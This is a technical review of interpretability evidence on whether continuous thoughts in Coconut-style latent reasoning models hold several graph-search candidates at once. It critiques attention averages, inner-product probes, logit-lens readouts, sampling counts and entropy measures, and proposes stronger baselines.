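Each head's attention weights sum to one, so the weights of eight heads sum to 8 across the whole input. If all of this attention were split equally among the edges, each of the 36 edges in an average graph would get 0.22. The table gives the averages with their standard deviations.

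| Edges | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.08 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.20 |
| Reachable | 2.12 ± 1.07 | 0.71 ± 0.92 | 0.38 ± 0.72 | 0.29 ± 0.66 |
| Frontier | 2.12 ± 1.07 | 1.00 ± 0.96 | 0.67 ± 0.87 | 0.61 ± 0.95 |
| Optimal | 2.54 ± 1.03 | 1.72 ± 1.13 | 1.67 ± 1.20 | 2.23 ± 1.35 |

The numbering of the steps needs some care. Zhu and colleagues define frontier edges at step i as those whose source is exactly i links from the start node. By that definition, the edges leaving the start node would count as reachable at step 1 but not as frontier edges, and the two rows should differ. They are identical, down to the standard deviation. This makes sense only if the start node is the sole reachable source at step 1, so the column for step i must cover sources up to i − 1 links away. In the six-node graph, step 1 then covers A → B and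 A → C, and step 2 adds B → D and C → E. The construction works this way too, since the model computes thought 1 by attending from the start node to the edges that leave it. (When the same researchers compare thoughts with node embeddings, the two groups do differ at step 1, so the shift affects only the edges.)

Because of this shift, the query at step 1 comes from the start node's embedding, an ordinary token. The contrast in the first column, 2.12 against 0.04, is the sharpest in the table, but it shows only that the model can look up one node's edges. Step 2 is the first test of superposition, because its query comes from thought 1.

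At step 2, reachable edges still get more than 20 times as much attention as unreachable ones. The ratio falls to about 5 at step 3 and 2.4 at step 4. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because more reachable edges share the same 8 units at each step. But the model also becomes less selective, as attention to unreachable edges rises from 0.03 to 0.12.

The trained model also departs from the construction by attending unequally to reachable edges. In the construction, each of the four reachable edges in the six-node graph gets a quarter of the attention at step 2. In the trained model, the optimal edge gets 1.7 times the frontier average at step 2 and 3.7 times at step 4, where it takes more than a quarter of all the attention. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which always present the correct path. They suggest that the model prefers frontier edges because it has to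 predict a frontier node at each step, while nodes it explored earlier fade.

### The branches off the correct path

If a thought holds several candidates, it should also attend to frontier edges that don't lead to the answer. The table has no row for these edges. Because the groups are nested, the optimal edge counts towards the frontier average and raises it. If there are k frontier edges for every optimal edge, and the two groups average F and O, the remaining frontier edges average

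(k × F − O) / (k − 1)

Suppose, for example, that k is 4. The other three edges would then average 0.76 at step 2, 0.34 at step 3 and 0.07 at step 4. Since 0.07 is lower than the 0.12 for unreachable edges, the model would have dropped the other branches by step 4, even though the frontier average is still 0.61.

Zhu and colleagues report the average size of the graphs but not the number of frontier edges. Their standard deviations still rule out k = 4 at step 4. The mean of the squared values in any group equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation, which at step 4 is 1.27 for frontier edges and 6.80 for optimal edges. The squared values of four frontier edges would total about 5.1, less than the 6.8 from the optimal edge alone. The figures are consistent only if k is at least about 5.6, in which case the other frontier edges average at least 0.26. The same calculation gives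 a minimum k for the earlier steps.

| Average attention per edge | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other frontier edges, if k = 4 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.07 (impossible) |
| Other frontier edges, lowest possible | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Unreachable edges | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

If each figure pools all the edges of a group across the test set, as the large standard deviations suggest, the other frontier edges get at least 15 times as much attention as unreachable ones at step 2 and at least twice as much at step 4. The step-4 figure is also weaker evidence because its column may include three-link questions. Their paths have already ended by step 4, so they have no optimal edge there, and much of the attention to other frontier edges could come from them.

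Even a clear excess of attention to these edges doesn't prove that the thought holds several nodes, because one node can have several outgoing edges. If the six-node graph also had an edge from C to a new node G, a committed state that encodes only C would attend to both C → E and C → G. Both are frontier edges, but only C → E is optimal. A better test would separately measure attention to edges that leave the other frontier nodes, such as B → D, because we wouldn't expect a vector that encodes only C to attend to them.

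The averages could also combine questions in which the model commits to different nodes. At step 2, the optimal edge gets 1.72 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1.13. Suppose thought 1 always encodes a single node, and it is the right one in 70 percent of questions. If the optimal edge gets 2.46 units in those questions and none in the rest, the mean and standard deviation are the same. Publishing the weights for individual questions would show whether the model commits to one node in each.

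The model's accuracy counts against this second possibility. A model that chose the wrong branch in 30 percent of questions would have to recover from nearly all of those mistakes to answer almost everything correctly. To choose the right branch every time, it would have to work out the route in advance, and two layers seem too few for that, given that the model without reasoning steps answered only 75 percent of questions correctly. The accuracy and the attention at step 2 together make it likely that thought 1 holds several nodes. The evidence that thought 3, which supplies the query at step 4, also holds several nodes is much weaker.

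### What the weights leave out

An attention weight scales the value a head reads from a position, so even a large weight adds almost nothing if that value is close to zero. The construction uses this when idle heads attend to the opening token. Trained language models often have such a position too, which researchers call an attention sink.

A token with a small attention weight can also matter, so looking only for large weights can pick out the wrong tokens. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. In some layers, they found tokens that attended strongly to every other token except one, and the information came from that one. This can work because the weighted sum then lacks that token's value, and later layers can detect the gap.

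Summing attention over the heads also hides differences between them. Suppose four edges get 2 units each. Each of the eight heads might spread its attention evenly over all four edges, or each edge might get all the attention of two heads. Each head also has its own value matrix, so one head may copy an edge's target into the thought while another copies something unrelated to the search. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry note that averaging attention over heads has proved an unreliable guide to a token's influence. In their method for tracing a model's output to parts of its input, they treat each head separately and learn how much weight to give it through ablations, removing parts of the input and measuring the effect.

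Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions well before latent reasoning. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* showed that text classifiers could often make the same prediction with very different attention weights. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a model's own weights can still be informative even if other weights would work, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. Both papers tested attention by altering it, whereas the table above only records it.

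The answer marker can receive the two candidates through different attention patterns. In the construction, it gets them from the reasoning marker. In their follow-up, Zhu and colleagues found this route in some trained models. In others, the answer marker attended directly to the candidates in layer 1. In still others, the continuous thoughts copied the candidates in layer 1, and the answer marker attended to the thoughts in layer 2. The route varied with the settings and the random seed, so a model that lacks the construction's attention pattern may still work as the theory describes.

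The attention weights also don't show whether the nodes a thought picks up affect the answer. In *Read, Replace, Never Rewrite*, Ștefănescu (2026) retrained the two-layer model and found that editing a single branch of a thought had no effect except at the final readout step.

### Attention at the answer

In *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models into Coconut models and examined what the models attended to while writing their answers. For each answer token, they listed the ten positions with the most attention after excluding the top one, which was consistently an attention sink.

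Their ProsQA example asks whether Eva is a boompus or a gerpus. The model correctly answered "gerpus", which it wrote as three tokens: "ger", "p" and "us". For each token, all ten positions were in the question, not the continuous thoughts. Their other example, from a set of school arithmetic problems called GSM8K, asks how much a woman earns from selling eggs. When the model wrote the answer, 18, it attended mostly to continuous thoughts.

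Cui and colleagues conclude that the model relied mainly on the question in the ProsQA example. This fits their finding that accuracy on ProsQA hardly changed when they ran Coconut without any thoughts. But the attention lists are weak evidence, because there is only one example from each task and the tasks call for different kinds of answers. The model can copy "gerpus" from the question, but it has to compute the number 18, which appears nowhere in the egg problem. Of the three tokens in "gerpus", only "ger" involves a choice between the candidates, since "p" and "us" just complete the word.

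The answer marker may attend to the question even when the model searches through thoughts. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the answer marker attends to the last thought in layer 1 and to the reasoning marker in layer 2. Layer 2 alone would therefore show attention to the prompt and none to the thoughts, although the last thought determines the answer. Attention to a thought can also be mistaken for evidence of search, because in models whose thoughts copy the candidates, the answer marker may attend to a thought only to retrieve the two options.

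### Search in a single pass

The question tokens may themselves hold the results of a search. Saparov and colleagues studied transformers that have no continuous thoughts and write no intermediate steps. The model receives a start node, a goal and a graph without cycles, and has to name the next node on a path to the goal in a single pass through its layers. They trained a six-layer model with one attention head per layer on 883 million examples, with graphs of up to 41 nodes. They designed the training graphs so that simple shortcuts would fail, and the model reached nearly perfect accuracy on new graphs.

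To find out how the model worked, the researchers changed its attention weights one at a time. Starting with the last token in the last layer, they set each weight to zero, or raised it to match the largest weight in its row, and recomputed the score of the model's original answer. If the score fell by more than a fixed amount, they marked the weight as important. They worked backwards through the earlier layers to find the weights that the important ones depended on. Finally, they replaced node names in the input to see which nodes affected each important weight.

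The results fit an algorithm that Saparov and colleagues call path merging. The vector at each node's position stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, or a set from which it can be reached. Each layer merges these sets. If the vector for node 1 includes node 3, and the vector for node 3 includes node 5, the next layer can add node 5 to the vector for node 1. Because both sets may already span several links, the distance covered can double with each layer. The researchers looked for this algorithm in 2,000 test inputs and found it in almost all examples for the trained models, but not in an untrained control model. They discarded important weights that fitted neither merging nor copying from nodes connected to the start or goal, so the model may also use other methods.

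This is better evidence than a table of attention averages because it comes from changing the weights and includes a control. It also shows that hidden vectors can store sets of nodes in a model that never feeds a vector back as input. That model stores one set at each node's position in the input, whereas a continuous thought holds a single set for the start node.

A deep enough model could therefore finish the search before its first continuous thought. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ links when it chooses its next node. Solutions in ProsQA have at most six links. Six layers are enough to look ahead nine, and GPT-2 small has twelve layers. If a fine-tuned GPT-2 searched this way, it would attend to the question when it answered, as in the example about Eva, and would not need its continuous thoughts.

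Fine-tuning on ProsQA probably would not teach a model to do this. Saparov and colleagues let every position in their model attend to every other, but a position in GPT-2 can attend only to earlier ones, so a statement near the start of the question cannot collect nodes from later statements. They also trained their model on hundreds of millions of graphs, compared with the 14,785 questions in Zhu and colleagues' training set. Cui and colleagues favour the simpler explanation that ProsQA questions are repetitive enough for a model to answer from surface cues.

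## What probes read out of the vector itself

Attention weights show which edges a continuous thought attends to, which is only indirect evidence of what the thought contains. Probes give more direct evidence because they take the vector itself as input. Results from several probes differ sharply between fine-tuned GPT-2 and small models trained from scratch.

### Inner products with node embeddings

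In the construction, the MLP recovers the stored nodes by taking the inner product of the thought with every token embedding. Zhu and colleagues did the same with their trained two-layer model, computing the inner product of thought i with the embedding of every node in the graph for each test question. They grouped the nodes much as they had grouped the edges, with the frontier now containing the nodes exactly i links from the start, and plotted a histogram of the inner products for each group at each step.

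They also trained the model three times with different random seeds and reported each group's mean. This table averages the three runs, which agreed closely.

| Nodes | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

At every step and in every run, the optimal nodes have the highest mean, followed by the frontier, the reachable nodes and the unreachable ones. The values can exceed 1 because the vectors in a trained model don't have length 1. A longer thought vector has larger inner products with everything, so comparing groups within a step is safer than comparing different steps.

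The construction predicts equal values for all reached nodes, but the trained model's values clearly differ. Because the groups are nested, the averages for the older nodes and the other branches have to be calculated from the group averages. If the groups were typically as large as in the question about Tom, the older nodes would average about 0.5 at step 1 and −0.1 at step 2, and the frontier nodes off the correct path would average 3.8 and 1.8 at the same steps.

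On these figures, the thought resembles the frontier more than the whole reachable set. After one step, the start node has almost disappeared, while the wrong branches are still well above the background. Such a vector might fail Gu and Fu's strict criteria because so little of the start node remains.

The results are less clear at later steps. At step 3, the frontier nodes off the correct path average more than zero only if there are at least three frontier nodes for each optimal one, and at step 4 only if there are more than four. The attention weights also gave weaker evidence for the other branches at these steps.

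Zhu and colleagues tested whether the optimal nodes stand out because of the training targets by training a variant, Coconut-BFS, in which the target at stage i is a random frontier node. It also solved nearly every question, and its inner products had a similar distribution, so the intermediate targets can't be the whole reason for the preference. Both versions still learn to give the right final answer, which could favour the nodes that lead to it, but Zhu and colleagues leave the explanation open.

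The probe can find a node only if the model stores it along the direction of that node's own embedding. This is a reasonable guess for Coconut, because the thought goes into a position where the model normally receives an embedding. But training doesn't require it, and the layers could learn to recognise some other direction as "node C is stored". The inner product with C's embedding would then be near zero even though C was stored, so a low value is weaker evidence that a node is absent than a high value is that it is present.

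A high value is ambiguous too, because it could mean that the thought stores B for further search or just that B is a likely next word. In a model that, like GPT-2, uses a single matrix for its input embeddings and its output layer, the inner product of a thought with B's embedding is also the score, or logit, that the output layer gives B as the next word. The curriculum trains the model to name a frontier node after each number of thoughts, so we would expect frontier nodes to score highly even if the thought doesn't store them for further search.

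### Switching back to words

In fine-tuned GPT-2, a category such as "lempus" takes several tokens, so there is no single embedding to compare with the thought. In the original Coconut paper, Hao and colleagues instead let the model produce k thoughts, inserted the marker that ends latent mode, and measured how likely the model was to write each category first. They calculated a category's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. For example, if the model gave 0.4 to the first part of a name and 0.9 to the rest, the whole name would get 0.36.

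Hao and colleagues work through a question about an individual called Alex, who is linked to four categories: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. After one thought, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, rorpus had the highest, 0.87, although it is a child of grimpus, not lempus. A greedy search would have committed to lempus at the first step. Hao and colleagues treat the probabilities as a value function, an estimate of how likely each node is to lead to the answer, and compare the process to breadth-first search.

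The written answers to the same question fit this account. The chain-of-thought model reached a dead end and continued with an invented link, "Every yumpus is a rempus". Coconut with one thought wrote a path that ended at an irrelevant category, and with two thoughts it found the right path.

For each question in the test set, Hao and colleagues also added up the probabilities of the top one, two and three candidates. If the model had committed to one candidate, all three totals would be close to 1. The gaps between the totals were wide after the first thought and narrower after the second. The model's probabilities were also more accurate for nodes close to the end of a path, where correct nodes got high values and incorrect ones got low values. Nodes further from the end got more ambiguous values. Hao and colleagues argue that this is why delaying the choice helps.

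However, we would also expect a probability of 0.33 from an ordinary uncertain prediction. The training solution for a question goes through only one of the four categories. If the model can't yet tell which one, it minimises its expected loss by dividing its probability among them.

The move from lempus to rorpus seems harder to explain this way, but it doesn't necessarily show that grimpus survived in the first thought. The model can attend to the whole question again on every pass, so it could find rorpus by working backwards from the candidate answers. The test measures what the model predicts from the question and the thoughts together. Running it on a model with pause tokens in place of thoughts would show how much of the pattern depends on feeding vectors back.

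### Tracking belief at each thought

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the thoughts without switching back to words by applying the output layer to the hidden vector at each reasoning position. They kept only the probabilities of names that appear in the question and rescaled them to add up to 1. They divided the names into four groups: the correct next node, wrong neighbours (other nodes that the current node links to), the target, and everything else. In the six-node graph, the groups at the first step would be C, B, E, and the remaining nodes.

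Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that, on five-link questions, the target had most of the probability in fine-tuned GPT-2 from the first reasoning position onwards, and no intermediate node overtook it. In a GPT-2 trained to write out its steps, the correct next node had the highest probability at the early steps, and the target did only at the last one. They conclude that the Coconut model works out the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it from thought to thought. Removing the thoughts barely changed its accuracy, which fits this explanation.

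In the two-layer models trained from scratch, by contrast, the belief moved along the path with each thought. On four-link questions, the correct next node had the largest share of the belief at the intermediate steps, while the wrong neighbours kept a significant share. Training first on full written solutions made the belief slightly more concentrated, but the pattern remained. Depth had a larger effect. In from-scratch models with eight or twelve layers, tested on three-link questions, the target appeared early and the belief did not progress along the path. Training from scratch therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will spread its belief over several branches.

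The result for GPT-2 is hard to reconcile with the case of Alex, because both groups fine-tuned the same model on the same task with the same method. The thoughts may mostly contain the answer, and the model may work out the next step from the question once the marker triggers writing. Hao and colleagues' probabilities would then reveal little about the thoughts. Using both readouts on a single trained model would test this. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 only once, and tracked belief on 300 questions for Coconut but on only 50 of those for the written-reasoning model.

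Their grouping also limits what the from-scratch result can show. It counts a node as a wrong neighbour only if it is an incorrect next step from the current node on the correct path. After two steps in the six-node graph, the correct next node is E, reached from C. D is reached from B, so it counts as "other", even though the construction stores it as strongly as E. A model that kept all the children of the correct node and dropped every other branch would therefore produce the same pattern as a full breadth-first search. The wrong neighbours are evidence that a thought holds several immediate options, but not that a wrong branch survives for more than one step.

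The results also depend on which words are tracked. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues repeated the test on ProntoQA, a logic task where the answer is "True" or "False". When they tracked the categories, about 80 percent of the belief went to "other" throughout, and the thoughts seemed to contain nothing useful. When they tracked "True" and "False", the correct label already had about 93 percent of the belief before the first thought. Its share fell to about 60 percent during the thoughts and recovered afterwards.

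Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found exceptions to the average in 17 of 500 ProsQA test questions, which fine-tuned GPT-2 answered correctly with its thoughts and incorrectly without them. On those questions, the target got only 25 to 35 percent of the belief and "other" got about 70 percent. The model may do some useful computation in its thoughts on the few questions it can't answer directly.

The logit lens and the inner products both assume that the model stores a node along the direction the output layer uses for it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues justify this by noting that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output. But the shared matrix also makes the two readouts almost the same measurement, before and after a softmax, so their agreement on from-scratch models is not independent confirmation.

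The softmax makes a vector look more as if it holds a single node. With the sizes from Tom's question, the two frontier nodes at step 1 have average inner products of 6.6 and 3.8 in Zhu and colleagues' model, both far above the background of −0.3. If these are also the logits, the gap of 2.8 becomes a ratio of about 16 to 1, or 94 percent against 6 percent. A probe that reads the inner products would show two stored nodes, while one that reads the softmax probabilities would suggest that the vector holds mostly one.

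### A hundred continuations from one thought

Cui and colleagues tried to count the alternatives by sampling. They used GPT-2 with Coconut on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, because this combination relied least on shortcuts. If a thought holds several possible solutions, a model that continues from it in words should produce different next steps on different attempts.

Cui and colleagues first had to change how the model was trained. After the full curriculum, it often gave its final answer as soon as latent mode ended, even after a single thought, so there was no next step to observe. They suggest that the later training stages had overwritten what the model learned in the earlier ones. Mixing examples from the earlier stages into the later ones brought back the written steps and raised accuracy from 34.1 to 41.1 percent.

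For each problem, the improved model took one to five latent steps, then wrote the rest of the solution by sampling each token from its predicted probabilities. Cui and colleagues sampled 100 continuations from each latent prefix. For comparison, a model first wrote the same number of steps in words, always choosing the most probable token, and then sampled the rest. The table shows the averages.

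| Steps before sampling | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different next steps, latent | 18.75 | 20.38 | 20.00 | 17.22 | 15.84 |
| Different next steps, written | 3.68 | 3.31 | 2.73 | 2.01 | 1.27 |
| Different final answers, latent | 28.35 | 25.50 | 21.82 | 17.74 | 15.84 |
| Different final answers, written | 9.32 | 6.59 | 4.17 | 2.42 | 1.37 |
| Pass@100, latent (%) | 82.3 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 70.4 | 69.1 |
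| Pass@100, written (%) | 62.2 | 55.3 | 48.3 | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| Majority vote, latent (%) | 44.2 | 41.7 | 40.0 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Majority vote, written (%) | 44.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |

Pass@100 is the share of problems for which at least one of the 100 answers is correct. Majority vote uses the most common answer. If the correct answer comes up three times and one wrong answer comes up 40 times, the problem counts as solved under pass@100 but not under majority vote.

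Cui and colleagues conclude that a latent step can encode many possibilities, but that the model doesn't carry out a breadth-first search. They argue that such a search would accumulate possibilities with every step, whereas the number of different next steps rises slightly and then falls, and the number of final answers falls from the start. They infer that the model prunes, dropping some candidates before it has explored them fully. Since majority voting doesn't improve, they also think the model struggles to pick out the correct candidate from those it keeps.

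The falling counts could come from pruning or from reaching the end of the problem, since even a complete search can narrow. In Tom's question the frontier has two nodes, then four, then two again. Arithmetic problems also have short solutions, and different routes often lead to the same number. In the egg problem, for example, a solver can subtract 3 and then 4 from 16, or add 3 and 4 first. After five latent steps, the average numbers of next steps and final answers are both 15.84, which suggests that the model usually writes the answer next. A perfect search would have only one answer left at that point.

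More fundamentally, sampling may not measure stored candidates at all. If a model gives 80 percent of its probability to one answer and spreads the rest evenly over 100 different mistakes, a hundred samples will contain about 19 different answers on average. That is close to the figures in the table, even though only one answer has a high probability and the rest are noise.

If the first thought did not record which calculation the model had done, the next step would also vary more and the count would go up. This test therefore may not distinguish a thought that stores many candidates from one that stores none.

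The comparison with written steps also favours the latent model, because the written baseline commits to one choice at each of its early steps before any counting begins. This could explain part of the gap in Pass@100. A fairer baseline would sample those steps too, so that its 100 solutions could branch from the beginning. The extra latent answers include the correct one more often, so some are useful, but a model that makes more varied guesses will also be right more often by chance.

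Cui and colleagues suggest that stronger supervision makes answers less varied. With all the reasoning in latent steps, the improved GPT-2 Coconut gave an average of 15.8 different answers, while CoLaR, which trains each thought to match an average of token representations from the written solution, gave only 3.2. But with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, CoLaR gave 7.6 different answers and CODI, whose thoughts have less direct supervision, gave 6.4. The strength of supervision alone doesn't explain how varied the answers are.

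### The effective number of candidates

Counting different answers gives the same weight to an answer that appears once and one that appears 80 times. Entropy takes the probabilities into account. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Raising e to the power H gives an effective number of candidates. If B and C each have probability 0.5, H is 0.693 and the effective number is 2. If the split is 90 to 10, the effective number is 1.38, and if B has all the probability, it is 1. In the example with one favourite answer and 100 rare mistakes, the effective number is 4.1, compared with about 19 different answers in the sample.

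For Alex, the top probability of 0.33 after one thought gives an effective number of candidates between 3.1 and 3.9, if the four linked categories share all the probability. After two thoughts, with 0.87 on rorpus, the number could be as low as 1.5. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measured entropy with the logit lens. In fine-tuned GPT-2, the entropy of the thoughts was close to zero at every layer, which means about one effective candidate. In the two-layer model trained from scratch, entropy was higher for continuous thoughts than for written steps.

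The effective number describes how widely a model spreads its probability, but it can't separate stored candidates from ordinary uncertainty.

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, extended the idea from single words to whole solutions. They trained models to reason with soft tokens, so each latent step gives a probability for every word in the vocabulary. To get alternative solutions, they asked GPT-5 to write other valid chains of calculations for the GSM8K test problems, then removed the faulty ones by hand and discarded near-duplicates. After this filtering, 1,310 of the 1,319 problems had more than one chain.

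They then line up each chain with the latent steps, so that a fixed number of its tokens corresponds to each step. The support for chain m at a step is the total probability of its tokens there, counting only tokens among the 100 most probable. The rest of the calculation is

score(m) = average over steps of ln(support for m + ε)

P(m) = exp(score(m)) / Σⱼ exp(score(j))

effective global parallelism = exp(−Σ P(m) ln P(m))

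where ε is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The result was about three to four chains on average. The second most likely chain had, on average, more than 0.6 times the probability of the first. Deng and colleagues conclude that their models reason along several paths at once.

The formula averages the scores over the steps instead of adding them, which makes parallel reasoning easy to find. Suppose one chain has twice as much support as another at each of four steps. Multiplying the evidence across steps would favour the first chain by 16 to 1, for an effective number of 1.25. Averaging keeps the ratio at 2 to 1, however many steps there are, for an effective number of 1.89.

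That would count as parallel reasoning, since Deng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.7. They chose this value because different chains can overlap, and they describe it as roughly a 70 to 30 split. But their formula gives 1.84 for a 70 to 30 split and 1.7 for a split of about 78 to 22, so the threshold is less strict than they intended.

A fixed threshold also can't handle the overlap between solutions. The two ways of solving the egg problem share many numbers and symbols, so a latent step that encodes only one of them will give support to both. Deng and colleagues found more parallelism in models that compress more tokens into each latent step, but more tokens per step also means more chances for overlap. A separate test confirmed that their models pack several tokens of a single chain into one step, so a vector can be a mixture of many words without containing any alternatives. Applying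 the measure to a model that follows one written chain would show how much of the three to four comes from overlap alone.

In *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems*, Seddik and Fard (2026) adapted the measure to models that pass hidden vectors to each other. They score several candidate plans against each vector, and report that their training method maintains and slightly increases superposition. However, a higher value does not always mean richer content. In Deng and colleagues' formula, a thought that supported none of the chains would score them all equally, making the effective number as high as possible.

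## Telling several stored candidates from an average or noise

In Zhu and colleagues' construction, a thought that holds nodes B and C is an average of their embeddings, and a probe can recover both nodes from it. Suppose all node embeddings are perpendicular and have length 1, and let b and c be the embeddings of B and C. The model rescales its vectors to length 1, which turns both the sum b + c and the average (b + c)/2 into (b + c)/√2. That vector has an inner product of 0.707 with b, 0.707 with c and 0 with every other node's embedding.

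Some arrangements of embeddings make it impossible to recover the candidates from their average. For example, if a model placed the numbers 5, 6 and 7 in order at equal distances along a line, the average of 5 and 7 would be the embedding of 6, and no probe could tell whether the vector stored 5 and 7 or only 6. A useful test therefore checks whether a probe can recover each candidate from a single thought vector, and whether later layers act on each of them.

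### Simpler explanations

In the six-node graph, A links to B and C. The theory predicts that the first thought has large inner products with B and C and near-zero inner products with D, E and F. At least five other explanations can account for similar results, especially when the results are averaged over many questions.

| Explanation | What a single thought contains | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|---|
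| Averaged commitments | B on some questions, C on others | B and C have equal averages but are never both high on one question |
| Common centroid | The same mixture of all node embeddings every time | D, E and F are as high as B and C, and changing the graph changes nothing |
| Related embeddings | C alone, with b and c pointing in similar directions | B looks high even on graphs where A does not link to it |
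| Next-word uncertainty | A prediction that the next word is B or C | The weights follow the odds of each word, and B's children need not appear later |
| Random cross-talk | C alone, or nothing readable | B is no higher than nodes that have no link to A |

These can also combine. A thought could consist of a common centroid plus one committed node, for instance.

### Equal averages from different vectors

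Suppose one model stores both nodes on every question, so its thought is always (b + c)/√2. Another stores only one node per question, and its thought is b on half the questions and c on the other half.

| | Both nodes every time | One node each time |
|---|---|---|
| Average thought | 0.707b + 0.707c | 0.5b + 0.5c |
| Average inner product with b | 0.707 | 0.5 |
| Average inner product with c | 0.707 | 0.5 |
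| Smaller of the two inner products on each question | 0.707 | 0 |

The two average thoughts point in the same direction and differ only in length. That difference doesn't distinguish the models, because the thoughts of trained models vary in length anyway. Only the last row shows which model stores both nodes. To compute it, the experimenter has to take the smaller value on each question before averaging.

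A histogram of the inner products is better than an average, but it can fail too. A third model could store b + c on half the questions and neither node on the rest, without rescaling. Its inner product with b would be 1 half the time and 0 half the time, as in the committed model, and the same would be true for c. The histograms would be identical, although this model holds both nodes on half the questions and the committed model never does. The two models differ in which values occur together on the same question. Zhu and colleagues published group averages and pooled histograms for their two-layer model, and neither contains this information.

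The smaller value also works when the weights are unequal, as they are in trained models. Suppose a thought is 0.9b + 0.436c on half the questions and 0.436b + 0.9c on the others. The weights of b and c both average 0.668, but the smaller value is 0.436 on every question, so the weaker candidate is clearly present each time.

The experimenter has to choose the candidates from the graph before looking at the thought. Taking the two highest-scoring nodes would always produce a second candidate, because cross-talk gives every node a small random score. If a thought holds one node of a 23-node graph and the embeddings are random, the highest of the other 22 scores will average about 0.24 at width 64 and 0.07 at width 768. A fair test compares the weaker frontier node's score with the scores of the unreachable nodes on the same question.

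In another aggregate analysis, *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) tracked the probability of each candidate on ProsQA and found that nodes deeper in the graph tended to gain support at later latent steps, with a rank correlation of 0.833. This is good evidence that the model progresses through the graph, but it doesn't show that the model holds several candidates at once, because a model that held one node at a time and moved one link per step would produce at least as strong a correlation. The same analysis found that later steps could still change the leading candidate after the right answer had taken the lead, with a correction rate of 16.1 percent and a reversal rate of 15.6 percent. A candidate might regain the lead because the latent thought had kept it, or because the model had worked it out again from the question.

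### Traces of the previous step

Averaging can also create a structure that no single vector has. For example, in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) pushed a language model's hidden vectors along one of eight unrelated directions while the model wrote ordinary text. The active direction stayed the same from one token to the next with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch on the text and averaged its hidden vectors over the tokens written under each direction. The eight averages formed a ring in the right order.

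Much of this came from traces of the previous state that remain in the hidden vector, such as traces of state 2 just after a switch to state 3. The previous state is always a neighbour, so averaging pulls each state towards its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring. When Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation.

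Similarly, in graph search, a model that follows only one path could move from C to E and keep a trace of C. It would then seem to store two linked nodes, so finding two nodes from the same path is weak evidence of superposition. Much better evidence would be two nodes on different branches, such as D and E, because a single path never visits both.

Jerpelea eventually found a ring by searching across all planes, and it explained 38 percent of the variation between the averages. To check whether the fit was due to chance, Jerpelea repeated the search for all 2,520 ways of arranging eight states on a ring. The true order fitted best, while in two control models it ranked in the middle.

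### Baselines for probes

The equivalent test for graph search keeps the thoughts fixed and changes the graph. The experimenter randomly relabels many copies of the graph, computes the frontier for each, and checks how well it matches the thought. If the thought stores the frontier, the true graph's frontier should match better than nearly all the others, whereas a common centroid would match them all about equally. The experimenter can also remove the centroid by subtracting the average thought at each step.

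Randomly chosen nodes from the same question are another baseline, provided they appear in the question as often as the frontier nodes do. Otherwise the probe may only be detecting frequent names. To deal with related embeddings, the experimenter can assign names to nodes at random in every question, as Cheng and Zhang (2026) did in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*. Every pair of names is then equally likely to be linked, so training should not give neighbours similar embeddings.

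Trained probes need a further check, because a probe with 768 adjustable weights per node can find patterns that exist only in its training data. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which the same kind of probe trains on meaningless labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026) follows this method on small models that track a changing state. It gives each input the label sequence of another input, using ten shuffles across three model seeds. When the task was to track whether a running count is odd or even, the real probes scored at least 99.97 percent and the control probes between 49.8 and 50.2 percent. On a bracket-matching task, the real probes scored 100 percent and the controls about 24 percent.

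A probe that knew only the position in the sequence would score 24 percent. A probe for stored nodes needs a similar baseline, because most nodes are unreachable at first. In the question about Tom, the reachable set after one step has 3 of the 18 nodes, so a probe that always answered "not stored" would be right 83 percent of the time.

*LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) compares probes that recover the structure of a reasoning graph from hidden vectors with two baselines. With shuffled labels, the correlations with depth and distance fell to nearly zero. When the probe received a representation of each node's text in isolation, the scores stayed low and barely changed across layers. This second baseline measures how much the probe could work out from the words alone, which shuffled labels don't measure.

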